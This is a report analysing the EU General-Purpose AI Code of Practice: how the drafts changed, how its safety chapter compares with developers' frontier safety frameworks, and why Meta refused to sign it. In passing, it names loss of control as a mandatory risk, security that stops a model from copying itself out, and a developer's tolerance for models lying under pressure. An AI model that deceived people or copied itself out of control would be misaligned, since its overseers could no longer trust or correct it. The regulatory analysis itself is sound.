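At the plenary on 3 July, participants heard that the Code's provisions on public transparency would be removed because they had no legal basis in the Act. The next day, the European Writers' Council and several AI safety organisations wrote to the Commission, asking it to restore the wording of the second or third draft (European Writers' Council, *Code of Practice*, 2025). They argued that the companies would be writing these documents anyway, so publishing them would add little burden. On 9 July, a cross-party group of members of Parliament protested against the "last-minute removal" of public transparency (Bertuzzi, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, 2025).

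The code published the following day does contain a publication duty. The presentation may have exaggerated the cut. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) describes the measures as "limited" rather than removed. If the participants had understood the presentation correctly, someone restored a short version within a week, most likely because of the protests. Either way, the result is close to the third draft. It lists the documents to be summarised, but a company publishes the summaries only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and the company makes the first judgement about what is necessary.

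Several provisions outside these five also changed. The March commitment not to retaliate against workers who report risks survives only as one example of a "healthy risk culture", though EU whistleblower law applies regardless. Companies must still assess at least once a year whether their Framework is adequate, but the final Code drops the early assessment of each new model. Microsoft had asked for this cut in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, suggesting that the useful parts move into the rules on Frameworks and Model Reports. Torchio and Goodger list both whistleblower protection and adequacy assessments as removed, which overstates the cuts.

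Microsoft also got most of what it wanted on near-misses. They now appear in incident reporting only as an example of the patterns a company should mention when it reports a serious incident. Microsoft failed to get harmful manipulation removed from the mandatory list.

On cybersecurity, the chairs dropped the explicit minimum of RAND's third security level and let each company define its own security goal. That goal must still cover attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The third level is meant to stop roughly the same kind of attacker, so the standard changed less than the new wording suggests.

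### Fundamental rights beyond the fixed list

The final version still distinguishes between systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodger write that it no longer does. It names the same four risks as in March, and every signatory must assess them for every model with systemic risk. Gilbert + Tobin's description of the drafters as trying to "split the difference" is more accurate.

A signatory must now compile a list of potentially systemic risks that could stem from its model, covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It "will draw upon" a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, so it must consider these risks. Civil society organisations had protested in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that the third draft made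 measures on several of them voluntary.

A company must manage risks outside the four specified ones only if it concludes that they meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. A developer that believes discrimination depends on how customers use a model can examine the risk, decide that it is not specific to the most advanced models and stop there. If it finds a systemic risk outside the four, it must analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, but it has more freedom to set the criteria than it does for the four.

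The duty is still stronger than the March wording because the company has to show its reasoning. It must describe the search in its Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, and take into account relevant information from the office or the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. The office can therefore challenge a company that keeps finding nothing. Civil society did not get discrimination back onto the mandatory list, but this duty is the clearest case in the last round of the text changing in its favour against the developers' stated position.

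### Reactions and the finding of adequacy

CCIA Europe called the final code overly prescriptive. It acknowledged that the safety measures were leaner but said the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. The dataset rule had just been dropped, so the complaint mainly shows that the companies CCIA Europe represented had wanted further concessions.

Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that providers had obtained "important concessions" and therefore had no excuse not to uphold the code. He and Michael McNamara, who chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, had both joined the members' protest over the late changes. On 16 July they nonetheless welcomed the code as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). The published text may have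 reassured them, or they may have decided that further criticism would only give companies a reason not to sign.

On 1 August, one day before the duties took effect, the Commission and the AI Board published assessments that the code was adequate. According to the policy database Digital Policy Alert, the Commission found that the code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and contributed to the proper application of the Act, subject to future monitoring.

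The finding is weak evidence about the developers' influence, because the test was whether the code covered what the law requires. A text can do that while leaving out much that the earlier drafts had added. The Commission was also not a detached judge, since its own AI Office had run the process and sought the companies' support. The Board gave the member states a separate say, but rejecting the code on 1 August would have left providers without an approved guide on the day their duties began. Approval also left the Commission with no grounds for imposing common rules instead.

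## Which parts of the final text come from developers' frameworks

The final safety and security chapter most closely resembles the developers' own policies in how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The resemblance is much weaker in the rules on company management and on reporting to the AI Office. The chapter has to be compared with those policies because comparing the drafts only shows what changed after November 2024, not what the chairs had already taken from the policies when they began writing.

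### How the safety chapter works

The chapter's ten commitments centre on two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how a company manages systemic risk in general, and the Model Report covers a single model.

The Framework that Samwald and colleagues designed requires a company to set out its risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier, and the points in development at which it will run quick tests. The company must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached, and explain whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its release decisions. It has to finish the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it.

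Before it releases a model, the company goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. The four mandatory ones (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) always count, and the company searches for others.
2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or just a word such as "moderate".
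3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its Framework.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

The company decides whether risks are acceptable mainly by using risk tiers. For each of the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For risks it has identified itself, it may use other criteria if tiers don't suit. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities or users get around its safeguards. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or recall it, as necessary.

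The chapter requires safety measures that withstand deliberate attempts to break them, but it doesn't prescribe particular ones. Its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. The security rules are more specific and include encrypting the model's weights, running background checks on staff who can access them, and using isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself out. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. Models less capable than one that anybody can already download are exempt from these rules, since there is little to gain from stealing them.

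In the Model Report, the company explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. It also includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and compares the risks with and without safeguards. The company has to send the report by the time it releases the model. For its most capable models, it has to send an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

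The remaining commitments require a company to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk, and for checking that the whole process works. If a serious incident involves its model, the company must send the AI Office a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm. It must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports where necessary, but need not publish the full documents.

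### Thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds before the AI Office appointed the chairs. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, examined the three policies in August 2024. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists other elements the policies share, including tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, a schedule for those tests, plans for oversight by boards or third parties, and regular updates to the policy. The code has a counterpart to each of these.

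By December 2025 there were twelve such policies, and METR had updated its comparison with the matching passages of the code. Some of the policies are newer than the code, so the update is more useful for finding similarities than for explaining them. Only the older policies can show what the chairs started from. For example, Google DeepMind reassesses a model under version 3.0 of its framework if the "justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable" no longer holds. Measure 7.6 of the code has nearly the same phrase, but version 3.0 came out in September 2025, two months after the code, so Google DeepMind probably took the phrase from the chairs.

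The order of events suggests that the Code borrowed the idea of thresholds from developers' frameworks, but the developers did not come up with it alone. METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, a few months before Anthropic first tried it out.

Risk limits are also much older than AI, but the developers define their thresholds by what a model can do, not by how much expected harm is tolerable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the code's chairs, contrasts this with aviation and nuclear power, where companies use explicit quantitative risk thresholds. The code follows the developers' approach, since its tiers must be based on capabilities, while risk estimates are optional. If the chairs had drawn mainly on older industries, the code would probably require risk estimates and make capabilities optional. This is the best evidence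 in the final text that the chairs built on the developers' method.

The chairs then tightened the requirements for risk tiers. A company must define measurable tiers for all four mandatory risks, include at least one tier its model has not yet reached, and justify to the AI Office why staying within the company's criteria keeps the risk acceptable. Soder and Prović write that the code mirrors OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies but adds specificity, "such as pre-defining risk thresholds". That is a poor example, because such thresholds were already the core of those policies, and what the code adds is the duty to defend them to a regulator.

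The code does not specify where the tiers should lie. METR notes in its template for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that the sample tiers and their safeguards "are not prescribed by the Code of Practice".

The if-then commitments changed more when they were adopted into the code. Anthropic's policy sets out its stricter protections in detail, while the code requires a company to describe the safeguards for each tier only at a high level. The company must carry out what its Framework describes, but it may revise the Framework if it records how and why. Ultimately, the company is bound by its own judgment of whether the risk is acceptable.

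Commitments to stop also predated the code. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The policies differ in who can override these conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on a release and may accept "any residual risks". The code still lets a company's leaders make that decision, but requires them to explain in the Model Report how they reached it.

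### Security, testing and reports

On security, developers and chairs used the same outside source, RAND's work on protecting model weights. Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic refer to it in their policies. The code cites RAND's report as an example of guidance, and the code's minimum security goal is close to RAND's third level.

On security, the code is stricter than at least one leading developer's framework. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework recommends only RAND's second security level for its first thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and reserves the third for models that substantially accelerate AI research. The code sets the goal of stopping a third-level attacker for every model that isn't exempt, although a company may phase in the measures as the model becomes more capable. Anthropic was closer to the code, since the stricter protections it adopted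 for Claude Opus 4 should withstand organised criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies.

The case for developers' influence is weaker for the timing of tests. Anthropic runs a comprehensive assessment when a model is notably more capable than the last one it assessed, which can mean a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale that accounts for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. Microsoft also screens its models at least every six months. The code uses a six-month interval for updated Model Reports, but that is such a common reporting period that the match is little evidence of influence. The chairs let each company choose its own trigger points for the quick tests during development.

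The code's rules on drawing out a model's abilities are closer in substance to developers' frameworks. Anthropic's policy calls for testing models without their safety training and with the resources a realistic attacker would have. The code similarly requires evaluators to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. Developers put this in writing first, but METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute, where the vice-chair Alexander Zacherl had worked, also tested frontier models and knew how to do it.

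The detailed justification that a company gives in its Model Report serves the same purpose as a safety case, although the chairs don't use that term. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers used safety cases in industries such as nuclear power long before AI developers adopted them. Google DeepMind now requires one before it deploys a model that has reached a threshold, and Anthropic writes a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report for similar purposes.

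The code mainly changes who reads a developer's safety argument. At Google DeepMind, an internal body decides whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic publishes summaries and shows fuller versions to some of its staff. Under the code, the AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions.

### The choice of risks

The code's risk list overlaps heavily with the developers' policies, but the chairs could also have taken much of it from Recital 110 of the Act, which legislators agreed before the drafting of the code began. The recital mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control, and disinformation. The code's entry on weapons also uses the recital's phrase about lower "barriers to entry". However, the recital itself refers to "international approaches", which the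 leading developers had helped to shape.

The recital also mentions harmful bias and discrimination, which the chairs left off the mandatory list. The developers' policies do not fully explain that choice. In METR's comparison, eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons in some form. Only two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, treat manipulation, which is on the mandatory list, as a separate risk. The same number, NVIDIA's and Cohere's, cover discrimination.

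In April 2025, while the chairs were still writing the code, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The chairs kept manipulation in the code anyway, and Google DeepMind added it to its own framework after the code came out. That may be a coincidence, since the company also researches manipulation, but it fits a pattern in which the code also influenced developers.

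Automated AI research is one of the most common thresholds in the developers' policies. The code groups it with other concerns under "loss of control". A company can still make it a separate tier, but the code does not require this.

### What the developers' policies lacked

The quality of the developers' policies matters if the chairs built on them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises this work. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, a supporting quotation and their reasoning.

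Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would have scored 54%.

These scores depend heavily on the criteria used. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter risk management, and took their criteria from an earlier paper that some of them had written. They compared a field a few years old with industries that have decades of accidents to learn from. They also scored only companies' written commitments, not whether those commitments worked in practice or whether the companies kept them. The gaps that recur across the industry are more informative than the total scores, and the code addresses most of them.

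| Gap in the developers' policies | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Most companies score near zero on finding previously unknown risks | A structured search for further risks, and open-ended testing of the model |
| The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer is 0%, and seven of twelve score 0% on internal audit | Clear responsibilities for oversight, management, monitoring and assurance |
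| Some companies weakened commitments without a clear justification | A log of how and why the Framework changed |
| Every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate | Acceptance criteria that the company writes and justifies itself |
| Safeguards against loss of control are mostly research plans | "Appropriate" safeguards, with no specific ones for loss of control |

The rules on management are the clearest case where the chairs drew on something other than developers' policies. Only Anthropic had described a role like an executive risk officer in detail. A larger company can meet the code's requirement by giving oversight to a board committee or independent body, and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The abstract of the European Commission's study of these rules, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code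 of Practice* (October 2026), describes them as reflecting best practice from other safety-critical industries.

Most duties towards the AI Office had no general counterpart in the developers' policies either. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its basic protections, but that is far less than the code requires. Signatories also have to:

- give the AI Office full versions of documents that they might otherwise keep private or publish only in part;
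- report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, most of which match those that the Act sets for high-risk AI systems;
- forecast when their models will reach higher risk tiers;
- give independent researchers access after release, refrain from retaliating against those who follow the rules, and normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days;
- keep technical documentation for ten years after release.

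The chairs largely left the remaining two gaps in the table to the companies. A detailed rule on safeguards against loss of control would have been premature, because nobody yet knows how to prevent it reliably. The level of tolerable risk, however, is partly a political question. Better science can improve estimates of how likely a disaster is, but it cannot determine how much risk the public should have to accept.

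### When a company needs external evaluators

The developers strongly opposed mandatory external assessment, and the final rule is stricter than most of their own policies. For each systemic risk, evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of the company must test the model alongside the company's own team. The company must give them adequate time, information and access. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

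A company can avoid using external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model on the market before the code was published can qualify as a reference, even if nobody assessed it under the code, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company can therefore release a modest successor to one of its own 2025 models without external evaluators. It cannot use a competitor's closed model as the reference, because it would need access to the model's parameters and everything else required for a full assessment.

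If a reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence suggests it is dangerous, a company that relied on it for the exemption has six months to find another reference model or carry out the assessments it skipped.

A company may also go ahead without external evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones. It must start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evidence as an additional uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. How often companies use this exemption will depend on whether the shortage of evaluators that providers complained about during drafting continues.

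External evaluators test the model, but the code does not require an outsider to audit whether a company follows its own Framework. The company checks this itself at least once a year and uses external assurance only "as appropriate". Anthropic had already gone further than the code requires in its voluntary policy, where it promised to commission a third-party review of its compliance roughly every year.

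### A model that reaches a risk tier

For example, suppose a company copies its cyberattack tier from METR's template. A model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The template requires the company to have security at RAND's third level before it develops such a model, and to verify users' identities before it gives them access to the advanced hacking abilities. The company then trains a model that reaches the tier.

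| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the tier (Measures 1.1 and 4.1) | The company writes the tier and its safeguards into its Framework and sends the AI Office a copy | The company |
| Early warning (Measure 1.2) | Automated tests during training show a jump in hacking ability | The company, which chose the tests and their timing |
| Full evaluation (Measure 3.2) | The company's testers give the model tools, switch off its safeguards and find that it solves 55% of the challenges | The company |
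| External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | The model is too capable for the "similarly safe" exemption, so independent evaluators also test it | The evaluators decide what they conclude; the company selects them |
| Acceptability (Measure 4.1) | The company adds identity checks, tests whether attackers can get around them, applies a safety margin and finds the risk acceptable | The company |
| Release (Measure 4.2) | Management approves the release | The company |
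| Model Report (Measures 7.2 to 7.7) | The company explains its decision and attaches any available reports from the evaluators, but wants more time for the full document | The AI Office decides whether the company is acting in good faith and may have up to 15 more business days |
| After release (Measures 3.5, 7.3 and 10.1) | Outside researchers test the model and publish findings; the AI Office asks for records and more test samples | The researchers and the AI Office |
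| Serious cybersecurity breach (Measure 9.3) | The company learns that criminals used the model and sends a first report within five days | The AI Office decides how to respond |

A company can still release a model that reaches the tier, but it must have the safeguards it promised and conclude that they are sufficient. If the external evaluators disagree, the company must explain whether and how their input affected its decision, but it can go ahead anyway.

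The AI Office takes no part in any decision before release, because the Act does not require companies to obtain a licence for their models. It receives the Framework no later than about a week before release, so it could question a badly chosen tier in time. But the Model Report, which contains the test results, may arrive only on the day of release. If the company has extra time to submit it, the office gets only an interim report of the company's reasons until then. After release, the office has much stronger powers. Soder and Prović list requests for information, interviews, fines and, in extreme cases, having a model taken off the market.

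If the company had set the tier at challenges that take an expert forty hours instead of eight, the tier would be just as measurable, but the same model might not reach it. In that case, the Framework would not require the identity checks. The company would still have to justify the forty-hour tier, and external evaluators could report that the model was dangerous. But only the AI Office could reject the justification, and the code has no threshold that the Office could cite when doing so.

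### Tested practice or self-set limits

In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs responsible for the chapter call it "the best framework of its kind in the world", while acknowledging difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They were judging their own work, but there is a good case for building on developers' existing practices. Companies had shown that they could run such tests before a release, and Anthropic had shown that a threshold could trigger costly protections. If officials had invented their own thresholds in 2024, they might well have chosen tests that the next generation of models made useless.

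Soder and Prović add that the code formalises an international consensus, which they trace through the G7, British and American government guidance and the Seoul commitments. This consensus supports the chairs' choice less than it seems to, because the Seoul commitments were promises by the companies themselves and not an independent source.

The practice was also less well tested than the argument implies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the effectiveness of developers' frameworks is still uncertain, partly because most of them are recent and outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply. Companies had carried out the procedure, but a few years without a disaster are not enough to show whether it prevents disasters.

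The critical reading is that the chairs let regulated companies set their own limits. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that broad discretion for providers, together with industry's part in writing the standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which act with little human supervision. The developers' existing thresholds illustrate how broad that discretion is. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so its baseline stays fixed. Amazon measures it against whatever is publicly available, so its threshold becomes harder to reach as other companies release more helpful models. Both approaches could be compatible with the code.

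A precise number doesn't solve the problem either, because it can be set at a lenient level. Under its own policy, xAI considers a model fit for deployment if it is dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a test of lying under pressure. Few people outside the company would call that limit demanding. It could not serve as a tier on its own under the code, because tiers must be defined by capability. However, the code has no rule on how demanding a capability tier must be.

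Critics can also point to the glossary, which defines "best practice" as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as best. This lets the companies set their own standard. Stelling and colleagues saw the same danger in policies that measure risk relative to competitors, because all the companies could relax their standards together. The chairs provided some protection by requiring a Framework to be "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice and including the forefront of research and governance. The AI Office could use that definition to demand more than the industry's usual practice.

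Each reading is right about part of the chapter. The chairs made the developers' procedure more demanding and added management and reporting duties that most companies had not accepted voluntarily. But they let the companies make the most consequential choice, which is the level of danger at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In 2025 that was defensible for risks such as loss of control, because no one could have justified a specific numerical threshold.

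Letting each company set its own risk threshold is harder to defend for biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon had each set theirs at roughly the same point, where a model gives someone without specialist training serious help in making such a weapon. The chairs could have written that point into the code as a minimum for everyone and let companies set stricter thresholds. The leading developers would have had to change little, and the AI Office would have had a firmer standard to enforce than a company's own justification.

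## Meta's refusal and the other developers' signatures

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code within three weeks of its publication. Meta refused, as it had threatened to do since the winter, and gave only general reasons.

### From the February warning to the July refusal

On 4 February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, called the code "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels. *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (Stieffatre, 2025) also reports his claim that the code created "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". According to Euronews, Kaplan said Meta "wouldn't sign up to the current draft" because it added rules that went beyond the AI Act.

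He was talking about the second draft. Over the next five months the chairs deleted all the key performance indicators, moved discrimination off the mandatory risk list and dropped the rule on datasets obtained from others. Stieffatre wrote in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* that Meta and Google were both still studying the final text the day after it came out.

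Kaplan announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July. His two reasons were that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He did not name any of these measures, though in February he had said which models he was worried about.

According to TipRanks, Kaplan also cited the European companies' open letter from early July, which he said had 44 signatories. The letter is weak support for refusing to sign the code, because it asked for a delay to the Act, and Mistral backed that request but still signed the code.

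Meta could also have signed only part of the code. *AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission confirmed on 17 July that companies could choose individual chapters. A day later, Kaplan rejected all three chapters without saying what was wrong with, for example, the transparency chapter, which mainly offers a form for documenting a model.

### Legal uncertainty

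Meta reasonably argued that signing the code does not settle whether a company complies with the law. The code gives signatories no presumption of conformity, and several of its provisions depend on judgements that the AI Office could later dispute. For instance, a company sets its own risk tiers without knowing which ones the office will find too lenient.

An October 2026 Commission study gives this complaint some support. It examines how providers should interpret Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The study finds the greatest need for clarification in Measure 8.1, which divides this work into four responsibilities, and it offers a detailed checklist. By then, signatories had been committed to the measure for more than a year.

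But a company that refuses to sign has even less guidance, because it must still comply with the vaguely worded Article 55 and cannot rely on the code to do so.

A company can lose a copyright lawsuit whether or not it has signed the Code. Although Kaplan did not make this argument, signing may add some risk, because rights-holders or regulators could hold a company to its public promises.

The Commission published guidelines on the rules for general-purpose models the same day as his statement, so Meta had little or no time to consider whether they resolved its doubts. But the guidelines explain key concepts in the Act, so they would not have settled every question about the code's own measures.

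### Measures beyond the Act

The official answer to the second complaint, as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, is that the code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This is legally correct, since a voluntary code cannot add to the Act, but it is less convincing as a description of the code's text because some measures have a much firmer basis in the Act than others.

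| Measure in the code | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|
| Testing models and managing systemic risks | Direct: Article 55 requires both |
| Naming particular systemic risks | Direct: Article 56 says that a code should cover their type and nature |
| Reporting serious incidents | Direct, though the code adds the deadlines |
| External evaluators before release | Weak: Recital 114 lets providers choose internal or external testing |
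| Published summaries of safety documents | Weak: the Act does not require providers to publish their safety reports |
| Division of risk responsibilities within a company | Indirect: the Act requires risk management but does not prescribe this structure |

Meta could therefore have named measures that go further than the Act's explicit wording. But "far beyond" exaggerates how far the code as a whole goes, because the legislators left the detail to the drafters. The final text also includes exceptions to the two measures with the weakest basis.

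Industry groups also disagreed about how well the text matched the Act's scope. CCIA Europe, which represents Meta and Google, said that the copyright section contained measures outside the Act's remit. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, welcomed a "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", as Stieffatre reported.

Replying to Meta, a Commission spokesperson called the code a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark" and said that companies that chose other means risked more scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. It is reasonable to object that using the code as a benchmark pressures companies to adopt its additional measures even if they refuse to sign, but Meta cannot avoid the benchmark by not signing.

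### Other possible explanations

The explanation that Meta refused to sign because it releases open models has some documentary support, since Kaplan raised the issue in February. A company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the code's options to restrict or withdraw a model are of limited use to a developer that releases its weights. But the Act's duties on systemic risk apply to open models whether or not the developer signs, and Mistral, which also releases open models, signed the whole code.

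Meta did not cite concern about training data as a reason for refusing to sign, so this explanation is conjecture. The copyright chapter covers web crawling, rights-holders' opt-outs and output that reproduces protected works, and a company might not want to make commitments on matters that could come up in court. But Meta could have signed without the copyright chapter, as xAI did.

Relations with the US government may have made refusal more attractive. *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* (Nover) describes Meta's and Google's criticism of the code alongside pressure from Washington. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that when the Commission published the first signatories, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign. Yet Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all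 signed, so the administration's hostility cannot by itself explain Meta's decision.

Meta's reluctance also predates Donald Trump's return to office. In September 2024 it declined to join the AI Pact, a voluntary EU scheme in which companies promised to prepare early for the Act. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon joined, while Apple and X stayed out, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In February 2025 another Meta executive, Chris Yiu, blamed European regulation for delaying the company's smart glasses. This broader opposition to EU technology rules explains its refusal to sign the code better than a dispute over any particular measure does.

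Commercial incentives may also have differed. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI services to European businesses, which want assurance that their suppliers comply with the law. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it probably had less to gain from signing. Meta has not publicly confirmed this.

### The developers that signed

| Developer | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | By 11 July 2025 | Whole code |
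| OpenAI | 11 July | Whole code, if the AI Board approved the existing version |
| Microsoft | 18 July, "likely"; on the list by 1 August | Whole code |
| Meta | 18 July | Refused |
| Anthropic | 21 July | Whole code |
| Google | 30 July | Whole code, with stated reservations |
| xAI | 31 July | Safety and security chapter only |
| Amazon | On the list by 1 August | Whole code |

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit and OpenAI the second, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* made the company's signature conditional on the AI Board approving "the current version". This condition was a small use of the leverage developers had held all spring, since any late change to satisfy a critic could have lost the Commission a prominent signature.

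OpenAI wrote that signing reinforced practices it already had, such as its Preparedness Framework, system cards and use of outside testers, and that this work had helped to inform "a workable Code of Practice". It also used the announcement to promote its business, launching a European programme that included work with governments and bids to join the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are large computing centres. OpenAI gave a simpler reason for signing in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), writing that clear rules give companies the certainty to keep building.

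Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters on the day of Meta's refusal that his company would probably sign. Anthropic announced three days later that it would sign, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic said that the code promoted transparency, safety and accountability, and that the required frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy".

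Anthropic also asked for flexibility, noting that it had revised its policy several times after putting it into practice. It wanted bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it had founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to help set evaluation standards. Developers could therefore keep shaping the code's requirements after signing it, particularly because it defines best practice by what providers accept.

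Google was less enthusiastic. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warns that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could harm European competitiveness. Google nevertheless signed without opting out of anything, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). It acknowledged that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's "innovation and economic goals than where it began".

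The next day xAI said that it would sign the safety and security chapter. Stieffatre, in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, reports that xAI considered other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions overreach. In the fuller statement in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI directs that criticism at the Act as well as the code. Because it did not commit to the transparency and copyright chapters, xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties in those areas.

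Reports of the decisions by Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon do not give comparable reasons.

### Why the number of signatories changes

The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, with about 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By 3 February 2026 there were 29, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). A copy of the Commission's page from April 2026 shows the same total, with 28 companies that had signed in full, plus xAI.

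The list then became shorter. The version from September 2026, on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 full signatories:

- **US companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER;
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

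xAI appears separately, which makes 22 in total. Some of the different counts therefore come from whether someone includes xAI, but most of the drop is real. Eight names disappeared after April: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was new. The shorter list was already online on 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission gained the power to fine providers. A count of 24 from March 2026 matches neither version and may rest on an older copy or a different way of counting.

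The Commission does not explain the removals. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission lists only those that agree to be listed. The AI Office may also have removed organisations that did not develop general-purpose models. None of the eight is a leading developer, so the shorter list is little evidence of how far the companies that lobbied over the drafts support the code.

Meta is missing from every version of the signatory list. Apple, which the AI Office had invited to the provider workshops, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing. Companies are listed only with their consent, so absence alone does not prove that a company refused to sign.

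### What refusal has meant for Meta

Because Meta did not sign the code, it has to justify its own measures to the AI Office and can expect more questions, including about changes it makes to a model after release. Neither Meta nor the AI Office appears to have published a gap analysis comparing Meta's measures with the code's.

In theory, Meta could be fined up to 3% of its annual turnover. That would be about $6.8 billion at the rate of its revenue for the first quarter of 2026, which PPC Land (2026) puts at $56.31 billion. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, but CCIA Europe had argued when the code came out that they would be at a disadvantage compared with non-signatories.

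There is little public evidence yet to decide between them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". His firm represents providers before the office. If he is right, Meta still has to meet the substance of the chapters it rejected.

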